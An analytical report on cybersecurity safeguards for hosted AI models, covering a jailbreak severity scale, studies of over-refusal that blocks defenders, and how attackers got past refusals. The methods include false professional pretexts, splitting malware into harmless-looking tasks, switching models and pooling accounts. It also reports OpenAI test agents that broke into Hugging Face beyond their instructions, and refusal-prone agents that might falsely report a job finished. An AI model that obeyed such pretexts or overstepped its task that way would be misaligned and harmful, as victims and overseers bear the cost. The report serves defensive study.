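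### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute was harder to settle because the two sides had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | A jailbreak scores higher if |
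|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the attacker further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker who knows the technique needs less effort and skill to turn it into a working attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to find or already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help a cybersecurity expert, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with AI models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that takes days of expert prompting but produces an excellent exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

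Assessors add up the four scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, assessors assign CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might raise it: the jailbreak has already led to a result that is severe in itself, such as the discovery of a critical new flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the weakness soon; or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another unfixed one to do more harm.

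Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example of how the scoring works. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is high, but the breadth score is zero if the technique works only on this flaw. The other two scores are both high if a single prompt is enough and is already online. If a trusted researcher instead needed months of specialist work and kept the method confidential, discoverability is zero. Assessors could raise the level even if the total were low, because one reason Anthropic gives for raising it is a hard-to-find critical flaw in very widely used software.

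If the same jailbreak finds the flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, although the model has done the same thing.

The rule against lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, so this fall to zero would not break it. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a later assessment makes a new comparison. To keep its ratings accurate, a provider would have to repeat the assessments as other models improve.

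The Amazon jailbreak would probably get CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's tests with weaker models are representative. Officials who disagreed would have to show that the technique could get something from Fable 5 that other tools couldn't provide. Both sides could have run tests to settle that question, so it would have been a more productive argument than the one in June. But the scale also reflects Anthropic's side of the dispute. Someone might regard any breach of the safeguards as a warning, even when the first answers are harmless, but the scale gives that warning no weight if the capability gain is zero.

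### Criticism and later proposals

Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, objects mostly to who does the grading. Although FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, he describes labs disputing the severity of its findings, setting their own deadlines for fixes and giving no guarantee that they will act. He also criticises opaque grading rules and broad confidentiality agreements. A published scale would make the rules less opaque, but if the developer assigns the four scores itself, it can choose low ones at the start, so the ban on lowering the final level offers little protection.

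Adding the scores together can also understate the danger of a jailbreak held by a capable attacker. Suppose a skilled team spends months finding a universal jailbreak that produces expert-level attacks but is awkward to use, and keeps it secret. It would score high on capability gain and breadth but low on the other two axes, so its total might be only moderate. If the team works for a hostile state, however, it already has the technique and the skill to use it, so the low scores don't make an attack by that team less likely or less harmful. Assessors could raise the level at their discretion, but the case seems important enough to include in the formula.

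Security professionals have had similar trouble with CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of software flaws, because attackers don't necessarily exploit the most severe ones. Many organisations now combine it with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, or with SSVC, a procedure for deciding what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* assesses Anthropic's draft in light of the lessons from all three. It argues that because nobody will ever fully prevent jailbreaks, organisations need a standard way to describe their severity so that they can decide which to deal with first.

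Anthropic has said it will begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one an attacker is using to devastate a power grid. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic described the July version as an early draft and asked for criticism. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The proposal comes from an industry body rather than from one company and its partners, but it is not yet an agreed standard.

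## Measuring what refusals cost defenders

A severity scale for jailbreaks covers only the attackers who get past a model's refusals. Refusals that stop defenders are harder to count, because the provider sees little of what happens next. The defender may reword the request, finish the job by hand or switch to a different model.

### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of legitimate requests that a provider blocks, but a low overall rate can hide a very high rate for defenders. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, covers all customers. If security staff ran 2% of all sessions and the classifiers interrupted half of theirs, that would add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

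The time defenders lose to a refusal depends on whether they can work around it. Suppose an analyst makes 40 requests a day and the model refuses 12% of them, or about five. The analyst gets around most refusals by spending five minutes rewording the request, but one in 20 leads to four hours of work by hand. On average, the analyst loses about 80 minutes a day, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the rare refusals with no workaround. Surveying people only about how often they meet refusals would therefore miss most of the lost time.

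With safeguards on, models do some work worse or not at all. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points to a comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, scored 60.9%. The public safeguards therefore kept the model from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise complete. This is a general benchmark, so the loss on security work could be much larger.

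Defenders may also stop using a model that refuses their requests. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers who leave no longer generate false positives, so a provider's block rate can fall because the people it blocked most have left.

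### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face by using a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts.

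The responders then had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. They used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, extract traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruder used to control the machines, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests.

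The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable self-hosted model before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

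Hugging Face didn't name the providers, count the blocked requests or say how long its staff spent on them. The delay could have been a few minutes or most of a day. The saving from days to hours compares AI-assisted analysis with the usual methods, so it doesn't measure how long the refusals delayed Hugging Face. It does suggest how much time a company with no other model ready could lose. Many companies would be in that position, since few have Hugging Face's hardware or its experience of running large models.

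The blocks probably happened because a log of an attack contains attack code, which a classifier that reads the input will find even if the user wants only a timeline. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so if its models were among those Hugging Face tried, the blocks were mistakes under Anthropic's own rules.

### The safeguards on the intruding agents

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability they were taking. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

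OpenAI had reduced both models' cyber refusals for the test and ran them without the classifiers that protect its public products, to measure the most that the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents also ran without the usual system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) or the automatic review of risky actions.

OpenAI later tested those safeguards and found that its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and system prompt of its coding tool Codex cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of the original level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. However, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after the event. The Codex result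 also comes from models that exceeded their instructions, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would work against a criminal who instructs a model to attack.

The incident is good evidence that refusals can obstruct urgent defensive work, but very weak evidence about whether they stop criminals, because the agents ran without the normal safeguards. An attacker with an ordinary Sol account would have faced the classifiers, while one with an open-weight model would not. Hugging Face was right that no usage policy bound its attacker, but that was because OpenAI itself had removed the restrictions.

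### Reports from practitioners

Defenders had been complaining about blocks since April, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detect and block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic was testing the safeguards on a less capable model before releasing Mythos-class models more widely.

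*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) includes the error message from one such block. Helton, who does red-team work, had asked Anthropic's coding tool to find interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, scripts that a common programming tool runs automatically. The message suggested applying for verified access or switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model. An attacker could misuse git hooks to run code, so the classifier may have reacted to a real risk, but Helton had asked only about configuration options, not for help with an intrusion.

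Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days later but warned that ransomware was still forbidden. Helton then got the model to write ransomware. This shows that a user can lose several days to a questionable block and then, once approved, get the model to do something far worse than what was blocked. The block and the ransomware came from different safeguard settings, so they don't show that one classifier made both mistakes.

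Other reports are harder to interpret. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a user of the coding tool Cursor said that every action was blocked in an internal software project that had run for weeks on Opus 4.6. A second user reported the same error. Neither user established the cause, which may have been unrelated to the cyber safeguards.

Fable 5 drew more complaints in June. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 automatically redirected his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. The French site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that researchers were being blocked on tasks as simple as code analysis.

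The security company Endor Labs, by contrast, gave Fable 5 a set of 200 security-related coding tasks, and the model attempted all of them without a policy block. Zero blocks in 200 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the safeguards can't have interfered much with that kind of work. Endor Labs was testing programming, whereas Lee was investigating attacks, which could explain most of the difference. Developers fixing flaws may hardly notice classifiers that incident responders at the same company run into every day.

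Anthropic's own descriptions of what its classifiers block aren't fully consistent. In July, it listed reverse engineering of malware as benign. By October, it was warning ordinary users that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and advising professionals to apply for verified access.

### Studies of over-refusal

Complaints can show that a problem exists, but measuring how often it occurs requires requests known to be legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from authorized defenders, so any refusal was a false positive.

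Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues counted evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals, as well as outright ones. The rates varied widely by task:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
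| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The malware figure may be too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might contain. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. The team therefore describes its refusal rates as upper bounds.

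The overall rate could still be about right. The published agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers in the sample weren't refusals, and that the search missed about five refusals among the 100 unflagged answers. The full dataset has seven times as many unflagged answers as flagged ones. If the same error rates apply there, the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the answers wrongly flagged as refusals.

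Telling models that the user had permission seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements and kept the technical request, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a second attempt. But Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which would fit the result.

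Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. When a request with such a word also included a claim of permission, the rate was 50%, but the other published rates imply that this figure is based on only about ten conversations.

The vocabulary probably matters less than these comparisons suggest. The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on both attack-related words and claims of permission scored only 0.572, while predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently reacted to how closely a request resembled an attack, which is a difficult problem for people whose job is to study attacks.

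All three models date from 2024, so the study doesn't measure current refusal rates. It also tested the models on single questions, without the classifiers that providers added later. The models refused none of the log-analysis requests, but hosted models blocked Hugging Face's log analysis in 2026. The students' questions probably contained far less attack code than a full incident log.

Refusals could do more damage when the defender is an AI agent. A person can reword a refused request or do the task themselves, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might leave a system exposed and still report that the job is finished. Developers often state in an agent's instructions that it has permission to investigate threats, and the competition results suggest that such statements could make refusals more likely.

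Wording can also get an attacker past a refusal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three frontier models were given two versions of a request to collect credentials from cloud storage and delete the logs. Only the introduction differed, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other. If a model relies on the stated purpose, people who have practised stating it well are more likely to get help, and attackers have more reason to practise than defenders do.

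Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical content of a request instead. They score how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer supplies. They also score how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last two scores help estimate how much refusals hinder defenders, and a provider could use them to start by fixing false positives on common tasks with a large defensive benefit. But ignoring stated intent also means ignoring true claims of permission, so a penetration tester would still need another way to prove authorisation.

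A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) demonstrated this in biology with 141 prompts, in groups of three that shared the same framing but differed in level of risk. Refusal rates across 19 frontier models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

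Youden's J is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 60% of harmless ones scores 0.35. One that refuses 80% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.75, although it lets more dangerous requests through. J gives both error rates equal weight, so a provider using it for cyber requests would still have to adjust for how common attackers are and how much harm they could do. Matched prompts would also be valuable in cybersecurity, because they would show whether a model is reacting to a request's danger or to its topic.

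### Whether guardrails bind defenders more than attackers

Critics of cyber refusals argue that the restrictions fall mainly on defenders, because attackers can choose tools without guardrails while defenders mostly use the hosted models their employers approve. Hugging Face's experience gave these critics an unusually good example. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as saying "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Sacks saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue has direct experience of the problem, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because his company's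 business is built around open models.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) supports refusing clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed instructions on harming people. He compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends more on the user than on the manufacturer, and wants more emphasis on responsible use. He also accuses some developers of exaggerating the danger of open models to win favourable regulation.

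The critics are persuasive about log analysis. GLM-5.2 did the job, so a refusal by a hosted model delayed a legitimate user without denying attackers anything. The same reasoning doesn't extend to every cyber task, because a model that can sort through 17,000 events may still fail to find an unknown flaw in well-protected software. Sacks's own test, whether a Chinese model can already do the task, would leave some refusals in place.

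Hugging Face's responders switched to an open-weight model in the middle of an incident, which also weakens the claim that only attackers can avoid guardrails. Defenders still have a practical disadvantage, because a criminal can download any model without asking, while a bank's security team may need approval, suitable hardware and a check that the model is safe to use with confidential data. Preparation can remove much of that disadvantage, but small organisations may be unable to afford it.

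Defenders have also shown that they value hosted models despite the refusals. When the US government's order took Fable 5 offline in June, about 100 security leaders called for the order to be reversed, arguing that losing the model would disarm defenders, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). Their letter didn't endorse the classifiers, but they would have had little reason to demand the model's return if its safeguards had made it useless for defence.

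Providers have responded to critics mainly by offering verified access. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the intrusion, and Anthropic's lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis. This should help with the problem Campbell and colleagues found, because approval doesn't depend on what the user claims in the prompt. But Hugging Face needed its analysis within hours, so approval would have helped only if the company had applied before the attack.

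*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities. This helps companies find flaws before an attack, but it doesn't replace a general model for investigating one.

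### Whether blocks have become rarer

The providers also answer that their classifiers are improving, and Anthropic's figures support this. Axios reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with the release of Fable 5.1 in September. In November, Anthropic found in early testing that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec. If both reductions applied to the same work, 100 blocks on the original Fable 5 would have fallen to about 16, but this is only a rough indication because the two figures may cover different users.

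Cyber requests still seem to account for most blocks. Total blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and biology blocks fell by about 40%. If nearly all blocks involved cyber or biology, cyber made up about three-quarters of them on Fable 5.1 and two-thirds on 5.2.

Fewer blocks could mean that a classifier makes fewer mistakes or that it misses more attackers. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which would mean the drop in blocks benefits legitimate users. But the figures are relative and cover all users, so they don't show what share of defenders' requests Fable 5.2 still blocks.

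Each remaining block may also hurt defenders more than it used to. Anthropic still passes blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, as it did in June, although Fable has had two upgrades since. A defender who triggers the classifier now gets an answer from a model further behind the one they chose.

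## Tracking how attackers use hosted models that refuse

When a hosted model refuses an attacker's request, the provider can sometimes see what the attacker tries next. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish accounts of the misuse they catch. The companies choose which cases to describe, but these accounts are the main public evidence of how real attackers respond to refusals.

### How providers find attackers

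Anthropic finds abusive accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. After finding one account, the company looks for others that use the same internet infrastructure or operate in the same way. It gives each group of linked accounts a GTG (generative threat group) number.

Companies also pass each other tips. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about users who kept coming back to OpenAI's platform.

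Sometimes the only evidence that an attacker used a model is the code they produced. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a zero-day exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool and that criminals planned to use on a large scale. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped, partly because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini and hasn't named another. Without the provider's logs, outsiders can't tell whether the model refused any of the work or, if it did, how the criminals got around the refusal.

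### The 832 banned accounts

The largest public study of such accounts is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those the researchers knew enough about to identify the attackers' techniques.

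They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques, and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 attacker goals. The table shows how many accounts used AI for some of the most common techniques and for moving through a victim's network, which was much rarer.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
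| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, and only 54 used it to move from machine to machine after breaking in. Some of the others may have managed that step without help. Anthropic may also have banned some of them before they got that far.

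Anthropic now prohibits help with malware, yet 560 of the 832 accounts used its models to develop it. Guru and colleagues don't report how often Claude refused these users, so the figure doesn't show how often refusals failed. The study ended just before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with automatic blocking in April 2026, so most of these attackers probably faced little more than the model's trained refusals and the threat of a ban.

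The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. They added the three parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore shows how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether the attack would succeed.

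The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also found attackers using Claude more for work inside networks. Its use for finding valid accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are fairly small, so they are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size.

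Attackers' technical skill made little difference to how many techniques they used the model for. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This suggests that a provider should watch closely for requests that come from inside someone else's network, even if the user seems inexperienced.

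### Operations that Claude helped to run

A count of techniques can miss the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues gave the maximum score of 100 to the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. But its operators, who had told Claude they worked for security firms, had connected Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to open-source penetration testing software. Claude ran commands, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. The operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A classifier that checked one request at a time would have detected much the same techniques in dozens of less dangerous accounts.

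Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several more operations of this kind. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. The operators set up AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

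The group took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also tampered with the systems of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests. Older models helped the group with evading antivirus software, which Anthropic now considers clearly off limits and lists among the work it wants its classifiers on Fable 5 to block.

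GTG-50014 covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider.

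Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and worked with victims to limit the damage. But one intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Unless a safeguard blocks the requests as they arrive, reviewers have very little time to stop an attack like that.

The third group, GTG-10007, spent much of its effort finding new vulnerabilities. Its Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, Hunan, and two were undergraduates. Their agents took apart the software of network and security appliances, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

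The group also targeted about 50 organisations. It stole student data from an education technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The group presumably still has any exploits it had saved.

Anthropic's accounts of these three cases don't mention Claude refusing any requests. Claude may well have refused some, since Anthropic chose notable cases and an attacker who gave up after a refusal would be less notable. But the attackers clearly got enough help to do serious damage. Google's reports and Anthropic's chapters on other kinds of misuse do describe refusals, along with several ways attackers reacted to them.

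### False professional pretexts

Attackers often respond to a refusal by making up a better reason for asking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. The attacker later used the same story when asking for help with phishing, exploits and hidden access to web servers.

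Other groups have posed as security researchers or auditors. Such a pretext takes almost no effort to invent, and an attacker can reuse one that works. Google points out that the questions about the hacking competition would have been harmless from a real competitor, so a provider can't simply train its model to reject such stories.

A user's cover story may still help investigators if it conflicts with the user's other activity. APT31, a Chinese group that posed as a security researcher, asked Gemini to analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States, according to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The provider can then check whether the user has a link to those targets. Repeating one excuse across unrelated tasks is also suspicious.

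Attackers who keep using a model after it refuses can reveal information that helps defenders disrupt them. TEMP.Zagros, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, used Gemini to research custom malware. When Gemini refused requests, the group's operators pretended to be students or to be writing a paper. They also asked for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. If the group had left after the first refusal, Google might never have seen that script.

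A firm refusal doesn't always drive an attacker away, however. Google Threat Intelligence Group watched UNC795, a group based in China, use Gemini several days a week to fix code and research intrusions. Gemini refused to help the group create prohibited capabilities. The group also used Gemini to build a tool for auditing code, until Google disabled its accounts. Its continued use of Gemini for ordinary work gave Google more activity to investigate.

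### Splitting the work into harmless parts

Anthropic's clearest example of an attacker getting around refusals is GTG-30006, an Iranian operation that built surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. The operator then broke the projects into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions, where the safeguards worked less consistently. With Claude's help, the operator built fake login pages and a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

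A test of openly malicious requests would have given Claude a refusal rate of about 90% here, but the operator only needed the finished software and didn't need to tell Claude what it was for. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in GTG-34007, a pair of units linked to Iran's security forces. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of the tools the units used for surveillance.

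Malware can split the work automatically. HONESTCUE, a program Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini for a small piece of code that downloads and runs a file, then compiles that code in memory. Google thinks the request is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know that malware sent it. HONESTCUE's developers were probably still testing the idea and seemed to have limited technical skill, so splitting work this way may not require an expert.

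Splitting a larger project into separate requests takes more effort. The attacker has to decide which parts to request, check that they work and put them together. The model can also give worse advice if the attacker doesn't tell it what the whole program is meant to do. Experienced programmers can handle this easily, so refusals probably slow novices more.

Because the parts have to fit together, they may share file names, server addresses or unusual design choices, which an investigator with logs from several sessions can use to connect them. GTG-30006 made this harder by using free accounts registered to 16 separate one-person organisations, but Anthropic still linked them. If malware that contacts a model contains an API key, that is another clue, because the key identifies the account. PROMPTFLUX, an earlier experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite itself, included its key in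 its code. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

### Switching to another hosted model

If one model refuses, an attacker can ask another. The best-documented example involves an influence operation rather than an intrusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

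A case from September shows attackers comparing safeguards. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's responders turned to. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems to train its own models on them, a practice called distillation. Zhipu gave up on Fable because the safeguards interfered so much. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

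This is good evidence that strong refusals can stop someone from using a particular model's skills. It also shows that a provider's older models can undermine the protection on its newest one. A hacker who needed help with an exploit could make the same comparison Zhipu did, though Zhipu wasn't trying to break into anyone's network.

Software can switch between models automatically. Anthropic investigated a reseller whose customers included virologists in countries where Claude isn't available. The reseller's software sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would normally refuse. With a similar arrangement for cyber requests, each refusal would delay the attacker only a moment, provided the second model could do the work.

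OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more attackers were using several models, and its February 2026 report added that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Most of the cases in OpenAI's 2026 threat reports concern scams and influence campaigns, so these reports are weaker evidence about intrusions than Anthropic's and Google's. The June report covered Chinese influence operations, and the October report covered Russian and Iranian campaigns (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

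Switching models is harder for some tasks than others. An attacker with a short question can paste it into another chat window. In a long intrusion, the new model needs the context that the old one had built up, and it may be less capable. Each provider also sees only part of the work. The first may see a refused request and no further activity, while the second sees a user who arrives with a half-finished program and no obvious history. Unless the companies share what they know, both may fail to recognise the operation.

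### Pooled and disposable accounts

Bans have less effect on attackers who have spare accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that UNC6201, a group linked to China, had tried to use a public script that automatically registers premium accounts and then cancels them. The script is also supposed to handle the CAPTCHAs and text-message codes meant to stop automated sign-ups. UNC5673, also linked to China, used software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

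Pooling accounts helps attackers hide heavy use. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits, which would stand out on a single account. Pooling also weakens any safeguard that counts bad behaviour by account. Suppose a provider reviews every account that triggers ten blocks in a week. An attacker who triggers 100 blocks that week on one account will be reviewed, but if they spread the same requests evenly over 20 accounts, each account will trigger only five blocks and escape review.

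The largest known account pools belong to companies accused of distillation. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to one campaign. Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. An ordinary hacking group needs far fewer accounts but can buy access from the same kinds of suppliers.

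Those suppliers have to pay for phone numbers, payment cards and internet connections that appear to come from private homes, and they have to keep replacing the accounts they lose. Free trials and shared subscriptions cover some of the cost. The attacker may also lose saved conversations when an account disappears, although GTG-10007 avoided this by keeping its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions in files that its agents could reload.

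Accounts in one pool often share connections and software, which keeps the pool cheap but also makes it easier to detect. They may also behave in ways that ordinary customers don't. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Google recommends looking for network data associated with the software that combines accounts. Anthropic tries to trace a group of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind it so that it can ban all the accounts together.

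Even a coordinated ban may not last. The biology reseller regained access within days of losing its accounts in May 2026, and within weeks it was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic can require users it suspects to prove who they are, which should make replacement accounts harder to get. But GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, already had an automated system for passing identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, so a check that stops a casual offender may not stop a group like that.

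### Stolen keys and resold access

An attacker can avoid opening an account by stealing someone else's API key. Companies often leave keys in public code, mobile apps or poorly protected servers, and criminals run automated searches for them. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell the key, use computing power that the victim pays for, and hide their identity, because the provider's records link the activity to the victim.

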